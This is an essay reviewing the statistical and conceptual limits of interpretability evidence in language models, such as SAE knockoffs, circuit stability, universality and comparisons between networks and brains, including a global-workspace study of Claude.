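An SAE with 32,768 latents gives researchers many chances to find one that correlates with a property. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a method called knockoffs to control false discoveries in a search for latents related to sentiment. The search covered the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M and used 4,096 examples from movie reviews.

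A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It should have the same correlations with the other latents as the original, but it is generated without using the sentiment labels. Enkhbayar trained one classifier on all the latents and their knockoffs, and computed for each latent

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

If a latent tells us nothing about sentiment that the others don't, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. The method looks for the lowest threshold t at which

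(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

At t = 0.158, 129 latents passed, so at most 11 can have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the candidates represent noise or spurious correlations does not follow. A latent may fail because it concerns something other than sentiment, because another latent carries the same information, or because its effect is too small to detect in this sample. The 10% limit applies to the average share of errors over repetitions of the procedure, so the share in this particular set may be higher. The limit also depends on a Gaussian distribution describing the latents well, which is doubtful because SAE activations are often exactly zero. The method does not intervene on the network, so it shows only that the latents that pass predict sentiment.

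### How much a circuit depends on the sample

Researchers can test how stable a circuit is by repeating the search on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants. They studied GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and subject–verb agreement. They made 100 new datasets with the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original set and allows repeats, and searched for a circuit in each dataset.

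Méloux and colleagues measured the similarity of two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The average under the bootstrap was 0.561. Two circuits with 100 edges each would share about 72 edges at that value. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8, which would require about 89 shared edges.

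Part of the instability comes from differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the average effect. With EAP's estimates, it was often larger than the average. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem. With 100 independent prompts, a standard deviation of half the average leaves an uncertainty of about 5% in the average. Strong edges should therefore appear in nearly every circuit, while edges close to the cutoff appear in some and not others. Méloux and colleagues accept that such borderline edges could explain some of their results, and that an index that counts all edges equally may hide a stable core.

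The settings can matter even more than the sample. On the greater-than task, two variants of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, but they shared only three of their 35 distinct edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On the indirect-object task, the lowest index was 0.071, or one edge out of 14. However, all the circuits for this task were poor explanations, disagreeing with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work.

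### From one set of prompts to another

A circuit that is stable under the bootstrap may still apply only to one kind of prompt. Méloux and colleagues therefore also repeated their search on reworded prompts and on new prompts from the same sources. The average Jaccard index was 0.799 for the reworded prompts and 0.790 for the new ones, both higher than under the bootstrap. This is surprising, since rewording seems a bigger change than resampling. One possible reason is that a bootstrap sample typically contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and the rest of the sample is repeats. The averages are also not fully comparable, because the researchers did not reword the subject–verb agreement prompts.

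This test shows only whether a new search finds a similar circuit, while a claim about scope usually implies that the old circuit still works on the new prompts. The evidence for that is less encouraging. The faithfulness of the published indirect-object circuit depends on which name comes first, and the flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names did poorly on others.

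Rewording also can't separate properties that always occur together. As Joshi and colleagues point out, researchers cannot test whether sentiment varies independently of topic unless they have cases in which only one changes. In the original indirect-object prompts, the right name is always both the indirect object and the name that occurs once. No number of paraphrases that keep this pattern would show which property the circuit tracks. The prompts in which Wang and colleagues repeated "Mary" as well as "John" were more useful, because they broke the pattern and the model's error rate rose.

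### Through training and across model sizes

Many deployed models keep changing after researchers study them. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined whether circuits survive further training. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training.

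Individual heads did not keep their roles during training. One head in Pythia-160M became a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which responds to an item such as "Thursday" by making "Friday" more likely, lost that role late in training as another head took over. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

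To test whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the indirect-object circuit: detecting the repeated name, reducing the Name Mover Heads' attention to it, and producing the answer. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute. If ablating the S-Inhibition Heads lowers the logit difference by 1.2, and ablating all the heads that could influence the Name Mover Heads lowers it by 2, the score is 60%. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They did not change sharply when heads swapped roles and were also high in the larger models.

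This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but with a score of 60%, other heads may still contribute substantially. Some details also differed between model sizes. Pythia-160M, for example, didn't use the Duplicate Token Heads that larger models used. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions. All their models came from one family with the same architecture and training data, which may be why they learned similar algorithms.

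Tigges and colleagues found that circuits in larger models changed less during training, whereas Méloux and colleagues found that circuits in Llama were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. These results don't conflict, because Tigges and colleagues compared the heads and MLPs in circuits from different checkpoints, while Méloux and colleagues compared the edges in circuits from different samples of prompts.

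### Reuse in other tasks

If every task had its own circuit, explaining one would reveal little about the rest of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model than the one Wang and colleagues studied. They then compared it with the circuit for a coloured-objects task, in which the model reads, for example, that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the pencil's colour.

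Of the 32 attention heads that were most important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. In both circuits, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy a word from the list of candidates. The circuits differ mainly in how the copying heads find the right word. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads steer them away from the wrong name, while in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads pass them information about which object the question is about.

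GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours instead of suppressing the wrong ones. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit work more as it does with names, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The intervention also changed later heads in the way the indirect-object circuit predicted. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the overlap, because an explanation from one task correctly predicted the effects of an intervention in another.

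Different tasks do not always reuse the same components, however. Merullo and colleagues note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the indirect-object circuit. We should expect circuits to overlap when their tasks need the same operation, such as copying one of several words, but we should not expect this of tasks in general.

Sun and Toneva used their congruity score to compare how GPT-2 labels parts of speech with how it predicts ordinary text. The score was 0.48 across all tokens, and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar. This fits the idea that the model uses similar processes for both tasks. But the score measures how similar the activations are, so it might also rise if the two tasks use the same grammatical information in different ways.

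### Whether different networks learn the same thing

The third claim in *Zoom In*, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes strong and weak versions of this claim. Strong universality means that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality means that they follow common principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

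They trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. In their main example, the elements are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and the network has to work out the result of applying two reorderings in turn. Mathematicians can represent each reordering a by a matrix ρ(a), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two reorderings. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the logit

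tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal and c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. This is largest when c is the right answer.

These reorderings have six basic sets of matrices, apart from a trivial one, and the network used two of them. One records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, so it can't identify the answer on its own. The other uses four-by-four matrices. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits, and removing the rest did not make its predictions worse.

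The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this procedure in which each circle corresponds to one set of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues found the general procedure in networks with different architectures and for different groups. But the networks varied in which and how many sets of matrices they used, and in the order in which they learned them, even when only the random seed changed. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality.

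The algorithm can also vary, as it does between the clock and pizza networks. Whether it varies between language models depends on how finely one describes it. GPT-2 and Pythia both use Name Mover Heads and S-Inhibition Heads to avoid the repeated name and copy the other one. But Tigges and colleagues found that heads that suppress copying make the wrong name less likely in Pythia and the right name less likely in GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva also measured much lower average scores on this task between the two model families than within them.

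A researcher who has explained the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M therefore has good reason to expect the same main steps in Pythia-2.8B, but has to find out again which heads perform them. In GPT-2, the researcher would also have to check whether the steps are the same.

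## Comparisons with brain networks

If different heads in GPT-2 and Pythia can carry out some of the same steps of a procedure, a brain might carry out some of those steps too. Researchers compare neural networks with brains for two purposes. Some borrow methods and warnings from neuroscience, which requires only that the two fields face similar problems of inference. Others claim that a network resembles a brain in some respect, which requires evidence from both systems.

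### From selective cells to population codes

Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists changed their minds about the unit of explanation. Early researchers recorded single cells and asked what made each one fire. They found some that respond to bars at a certain angle and others that respond to faces. In 1972, Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" that explained perception by the activity of such cells.

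Later work showed that many cells can carry information jointly, which neuroscientists call a population code. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied cells in the motor cortex of monkeys. Each cell fires fastest when the monkey reaches in the cell's preferred direction, and more slowly the further the reach is from that direction. In a simple two-dimensional model, when the monkey reaches at angle θ, the firing rate of a cell that prefers angle θᵢ differs from its average by cos(θ − θᵢ). To decode the direction of the reach, one multiplies an arrow in each cell's preferred direction by this difference and adds up the arrows.

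Suppose four cells prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the monkey reaches at 30°. The cells' firing rates differ from their averages by 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. If each cell contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, multiplied by that difference, the arrows add up to (1.73, 1), which points at 30°, although no cell prefers that direction. A direction in a network's activation space is similar because it also combines many neurons with fixed weights.

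A researcher who looks only for selective cells can miss information. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues could still decode a task's variables from activity in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the individually selective neurons. Face cells are also less like labels than they had seemed. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao found that many of them respond in proportion to a face's position along one axis in a space of possible faces, and they reconstructed faces from the activity of about 200 cells.

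Research on vision networks followed a similar path. By 2014 researchers had found units in image classifiers that responded to particular objects. Ari Morcos and colleagues ablated units in 2018 and found that a unit's selectivity for a class was a poor guide to its importance for the network's performance. In 2020 David Bau and colleagues found interpretable units that did affect a network's output. For example, switching off units associated with trees in a network that generates pictures of scenes removed trees from the pictures. The two results are compatible because selectivity describes what a unit responds to, while ablation measures what depends on it.

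The same caution applies to decoding from whole populations. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related error in brain imaging, called reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a region that often responds to fear and concludes that the person is afraid, although the region also responds to other things. Someone who sees a "deception" latent fire and concludes that a model is deceiving its user makes the same inference.

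### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Nobody understands a brain well enough to check whether these methods give the right answer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore tried them on a machine that engineers fully understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, down to its 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

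They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing some stopped all three games, removing others made no difference, and removing a few stopped only one game. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use, and the games happen to use them differently. So a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not a "Donkey Kong transistor", although by the usual reasoning about brain lesions it would be.

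Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed, much as a visual neuron's firing varies with a stimulus, but these transistors do not represent brightness in any useful sense. Summarising the activity of many transistors did recover signals related to the chip's clock and to reading and writing memory. None of the methods revealed how the chip organises its computation into registers, an arithmetic unit and a sequence of instructions.

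Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and repeat every experiment exactly, so missing data did not cause this failure. Researchers who study neural networks have the same advantages and could still fail in the same way. For example, an attention head that matters for only one of three tasks may perform a general operation that the other two tasks do not need.

A chip is arguably a poor model of a brain or a trained network, because engineers designed it to run step by step with little redundancy. A single transistor may also be too small a part to study, and a researcher would learn more by removing the whole arithmetic unit. But choosing that unit requires a hypothesis about how the chip works, which the single-transistor experiments did not provide. Compiled transformers are a more suitable system for the same kind of check on interpretability methods.

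### Silencing experiments in birds and mice

Removing the same part in different ways can have different effects. Hu and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Timothy Otchy and colleagues suddenly silenced a region of the zebra finch's brain, and the bird's song immediately deteriorated. When they permanently destroyed the region in other birds, the song also deteriorated but later recovered. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so the immediate decline in song does not measure what the silenced region itself contributes.

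Ablating a component of a neural network resembles suddenly silencing part of a brain. Later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on, and they cannot adapt through learning because their weights are fixed. Self-repair is a separate effect that happens within a single run, without any change to the weights. A researcher could imitate a permanent lesion by training the network further with the component missing. If the behaviour returned, this would show that the network can manage without the component, but the intact network might still have been using it.

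A study of mice by Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) shows how a series of interventions can reveal organisation. The mice had to wait before making a movement, and during the delay, neural activity in the motor cortex of both hemispheres predicted which movement they would make. Each hemisphere might maintain this activity alone, the two might hold separate copies, or they might depend on each other.

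When the researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was displaced but quickly returned to the right pattern. A hemisphere working alone would have had no source from which to recover the plan. When they silenced both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues conclude that the hemispheres are partly redundant and linked, since either can maintain the plan and one can restore it in the other.

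Silencing one hemisphere alone would not have shown this, because the recovery could also have come from elsewhere in the brain. Silencing both made that explanation much less likely. Researchers who find that a network survives an ablation could likewise ablate both the original component and its suspected backup, and measure the intermediate activations as well as the output.

### Three kinds of connectivity

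Neuroscientists use "connectivity" in three senses, and each has an approximate counterpart in a neural network.

| Kind | In a brain | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Physical connections between cells or regions | Weights |
| Functional | Activity that is statistically related | Activations that are correlated across inputs |
| Effective | The influence of one part on another | Effects of interventions, which attribution edges estimate |

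Two latents can be correlated, or have a large weight between them, without one affecting the other. For example, if two latents fire on French text because both take input from the same earlier latent, their activations will be highly correlated, but ablating one won't change the other. Two other latents may have a large weight between them but no effect on each other because the first is inactive on every text a researcher tests. An attribution edge is closest to effective connectivity, since it multiplies a weight by an activation on a particular prompt. However, it describes a replacement model with fixed attention patterns, so it only estimates influence in the original network.

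The philosopher Carl Craver argued in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016) that a network diagram explains how a system works only if its nodes stand for real parts of the system and its edges for real dependencies between them. A map of correlations between brain regions may help a doctor predict a disease, or help a researcher find the borders between regions, without explaining anything the brain does.

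By this standard, an attribution graph's latents must be parts of the original network, and its edges must predict what happens when researchers intervene on that network. The instability of SAE dictionaries casts doubt on whether the latents are parts, and the error nodes clearly are not, since they stand for whatever the transcoder missed. The nodes in a diagram of attention heads are easier to defend as parts, because the network does compute each head's output separately, but the diagram's edges need the same tests.

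Researchers have the complete wiring diagram of an artificial neural network from the start, but even a complete and accurate diagram may explain little. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, recall the hope that a connectome, a map of all the brain's connections, would lead to explanations of the brain's abilities. They cite the judgement that such projects "overpromised and underdelivered", and give two reasons: circuits rarely correspond one to one with cognitive operations, and researchers who claim to start without a theory still have to choose which parts and behaviours to study.

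### Two frameworks drawn from neuroscience

Vilas and colleagues think that many interpretability studies stop too early, after finding a component that affects a behaviour. In their example, studies of factual recall had located facts in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model. A later study found that a fact's location did not reliably predict where an edit would succeed, although one would expect edits to work best in the layers where the fact is located. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the original explanation may have misidentified the operation these layers perform because it never spelled out every step.

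Their remedy is to describe a mechanism at four levels, which they adapt from Marr's three by adding a level of basic operations. For factual recall, the levels are as follows:

- *Computational problem*: given a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", return the attribute that completes a true fact.
- *Algorithm*: raise the scores of attributes associated with the subject, the relation and the two together, add up the scores and choose the highest.
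- *Primitives*: use pairs of vectors in which a "key" detects a pattern and a "value" supplies the associated information.
- *Implementation*: identify the parts of the network that contain these pairs, such as particular MLP layers.

Results at each level limit what is plausible at the others. Vilas and colleagues say research on speech advanced this way. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved, but they understood their function much better once they had hypotheses about the steps of the computation. For example, the idea that listeners must divide speech into segments led some researchers to study rhythms in the activity of groups of neurons instead of individual connections.

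Several explanations may still satisfy the constraints. Vilas and colleagues accept that both MLPs and attention layers can implement the key-value pairs in their example, so the algorithm does not determine which one a network uses. They therefore ask for severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail, and want researchers to check their methods on systems with a known design. A good account of a mechanism should also explain the model's failures. For example, it should distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it fails to give because the prompt was badly worded.

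Hu and colleagues start from the individual result and ask what it leaves open. They give five principles, along with a general warning that every result depends on how researchers made the measurement:

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
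4. Work out how the roles depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the choice of unit if necessary.

Applying the last principle leads researchers to revisit the first. If a circuit's heads change during training but its steps persist, the steps may be a better unit of explanation than the heads. Neither framework specifies how much evidence is enough, so researchers have to decide that themselves. Both frameworks are more useful for finding what an argument is missing than for determining whether a complete argument is correct.

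Hu and colleagues also discuss using a network to learn about something outside it, such as a brain. They argue that a mechanism found in a network is only a hypothesis about the outside system, because the network may have solved the problem differently. A hypothesis about the brain therefore needs independent evidence from experiments on the brain.

### Edge and frequency detectors

A claim that part of an artificial neural network resembles part of a brain may concern response, causal role or organisation. Two parts are similar in response if the same things activate them, and similar in causal role if they perform the same operation for the rest of their networks. The networks are similar in organisation if their parts also depend on one another in similar ways. Recordings can establish similarity in response, but the other two require interventions.

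Edge detectors are the most familiar example of a similarity between brains and artificial networks. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges and bars at particular angles, and the first layers of trained image classifiers contain units with similar preferences. The similarity in response is strong, but it may be due more to the structure of images than to anything particular to brains. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained similar edge detectors by training a model to reconstruct patches of natural images from a few active elements, without training it to recognise objects. The wiring also differs, since a classifier's first layer receives pixels directly, while the cat's cells receive signals that the retina and thalamus have already processed.

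High-low frequency detectors are more surprising, because researchers found them in a network first. These units in InceptionV1 respond when one side of an image patch has fine texture and the other has coarse texture, which may help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the visual cortex of mice that respond to similar boundaries. This is good evidence that networks can suggest what to look for in brains. Ding and colleagues proposed that the neurons help to separate objects from their backgrounds, but similar responses do not show that either the neurons or the network's units have this role.

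### Grid cells

In 2005 Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex of rats. Each cell fires at many places in a room, arranged in a regular triangular pattern. In 2018 two groups, one of them at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks to track their position from their speed and direction, a task called path integration. Some units developed grid-like responses, which suggested that brains have grid cells because these cells are a good solution to the task.

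Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested that explanation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks with different architectures and training choices. Most learned path integration, but only a small minority developed grid-like units. Whether these units appeared depended heavily on how researchers represented position in the networks' target outputs, including details with little biological support. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids came more from these choices than from the task.

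Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed a theory of why such networks learn grids, replied that their theory already explained which choices would produce them. If they are right, the disagreement is about whether those choices are reasonable for a brain. Either way, path integration alone is not enough to make networks develop grid cells, so finding them in some trained networks is weak evidence about why rats have them. The comparison also began with a similarity in how the units and the rat's cells respond. Showing that they play the same role would require evidence that both the network and the rat use the grid pattern to track position.

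### Language units in language models

In *The LLM Language Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network, a set of areas mostly in the left hemisphere that respond strongly to language. A person in a scanner reads sentences and lists of made-up words, and researchers look for areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the same kinds of text to 18 language models and selected the units with the largest difference in activation between the two.

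Ablating these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while ablating the same number of random units did not. The selected units also predicted recordings from the human language network better than random units did. Because the ablations provide evidence of causal relevance, the study is stronger than one that only compares responses.

This does not show that the units form a separate language system. People with severe damage to the language network can lose most of their ability to speak and understand language while still doing arithmetic or reasoning about what others believe. To show a similar separation in a model, researchers would have to find that other abilities survive when the language units are removed. This is difficult because the model receives and answers almost every problem in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units specialised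 in reasoning and social understanding, but found them only in some models.

Random units are also a weak control, because units that respond strongly to sentences may be more active in general, so ablating them would change the later layers more. Units matched for typical activation would be a fairer control. The choice of unit is also uncertain, because units selected in the residual stream are individual coordinates, which the architecture gives no special status.

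### The global workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claiming that Claude has representations that serve functions similar to those of the workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts it to the other processors. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

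They look for these representations with a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would, on average, affect what the model says now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at position t, h_final,t′ is the stream in the final layer at the same or a later position t′, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one direction for each token. An activation that lies along the "rugby" direction makes the model more disposed to say "rugby" at some point.

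The J-space consists of activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It is not a separate compartment of the network. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together may span the entire residual stream. On a given input, the J-space part of the activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the J-lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby direction made the model answer "rugby". They then split the activations for various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space, and made swaps of equal size with each part. Swaps inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps outside it.

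The method selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so this result is less surprising than it sounds, and experiments on other functions are more informative. When the model was told to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was among the strongest J-lens tokens, though the output didn't mention fruit. When it was told to evaluate 3² − 2 instead, the J-lens tokens included "nine" in middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

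The most telling experiment used a passage in Spanish. After a swap from "Spanish" to "French", the model said the passage was in French and named the franc instead of the peseta as the pre-euro currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The swap changed answers that required the model to reason about the language but did not change its routine use of the language. The definition of the J-lens does not guarantee this division.

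### Responses from neuroscientists and other researchers

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains responses from researchers Anthropic invited to comment. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, developed the version of the theory that inspired the work. They call the finding a landmark and see a close likeness to the brain in function, but list several differences in organisation.

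In the brain, a stimulus that reaches awareness sets off "ignition", a sudden jump to widespread and lasting activity, while a slightly weaker stimulus produces a response that soon fades. Gurnee and colleagues later added an analysis where early layers represented an ambiguous input as ambiguous and later layers settled on one interpretation, but the neuroscientists still consider ignition in the model unproven. The J-space seems to hold more than human working memory, with about 25 active tokens compared to the three or four items people can hold, although further analysis suggested that the tokens belong to only about six ideas.

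Dehaene and Naccache had also suggested a test of deliberate control. The model read a passage that implied "France" without naming it, and had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the "France" direction in the early part of the supposed workspace barely affected the model's ability to name France when it was supposed to, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. In the late part, the same ablation made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. This suggests that the concept has different roles at different depths, which a match in response could not show.

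In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims. The first is that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with, the second is that those representations form a unified stream, and the third is that the stream has the full structure of a global workspace, with specialised modules that all receive the same broadcast. They find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. For example, some attention heads copy J-space directions better than others on average, but each might carry only part of the space. On the third claim, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules.

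Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tried to reproduce the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda reports reproducing several effects, including a weak effect of swaps on what the model reported. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed, possibly because of errors in the replication or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate one, so a swap from France to another country may work only because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are related. In Claude, swapping the intermediate answer worked better in the relevant layers, which counts against this simpler explanation for Claude. Nanda is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a shared format, but gives no strong opinion on whether this amounts to a global workspace.

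The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom Anthropic did not invite, is much more critical in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* on The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most of the original theory's requirements and kept those that naturally accompany reportability, so they were bound to find what they were looking for. His criticism applies well to the experiments on verbal report, but less well to the Spanish passage, because the model could have started writing in French.

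Hoel also questions the boundaries of the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues place it in the middle layers and treat the last few as a "motor" stage that prepares the next word, but they admit that they drew this boundary partly post hoc. In Sonnet 4.5, a comparison of J-lens directions across layers showed three clear blocks. An outside analysis of open models found no sharp division, though Hoel warns that it was not an exact replication. Nanda found that the blocks were less distinct in Qwen, and Gurnee and colleagues say that sampling only some layers exaggerates the sharpness in their results.

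The evidence therefore supports some similarity to the brain in causal role, at least in the Claude models, because intervening on these representations affects report and flexible reasoning more than routine processing. The similarity in organisation is much weaker. The claim that "language models have a global workspace" implies both similarities, but the experiments mainly support the one in causal role.

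### Differences that limit the comparison

Researchers can see every activation in a network they have access to, and can rerun the same input with a single change as often as they like. Neuroscientists record only a small fraction of a brain's cells, and the animal is never in exactly the same state twice. Dehaene and Naccache describe swapping one conscious content for another as an experiment that neuroscientists cannot yet do. It is therefore reasonable to expect stronger evidence for claims about neural networks. A correlation may be the best available evidence about a human brain, but someone who studies an open model can usually go on to test it by intervening.

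Brains and transformers also pass information differently. A brain region receives signals only from regions that connect to it, so a region with no connection to it cannot influence it directly. In a transformer, every component can read what any earlier component has added to the residual stream. Whether it does depends on the weights, and researchers have to work this out separately for each pair. Information also moves only forwards through the layers, so a later layer cannot restore an earlier one the way one hemisphere of the mouse's brain can restore the other. However, text the model has already produced can influence its later computation.

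Nor does a network have anatomy in the usual sense. In an MLP, one can reorder the neurons with any permutation matrix P, as long as one reorders the weights to match:

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x + Pb₁) + b₂ = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Reordering the neurons within a layer of a model, while keeping their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. In a brain, position matters more, because long connections use space and energy, and neighbouring cells often have related functions. A "language network" in a model can therefore be a set of units with similar effects, but it cannot be a region within a layer.

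Function also has a different origin in brains and networks. Evolution, development and experience shaped the brain, whereas training adjusted a network's weights to reduce its error on a chosen objective. Anyone who defines a part's function by its history needs separate evidence for the two systems, even if the parts respond alike. Researchers can get some of that evidence for networks by retraining them with one choice changed, as Schaeffer and colleagues did in their work on grid cells, but they cannot repeat the evolution of the rat's brain.
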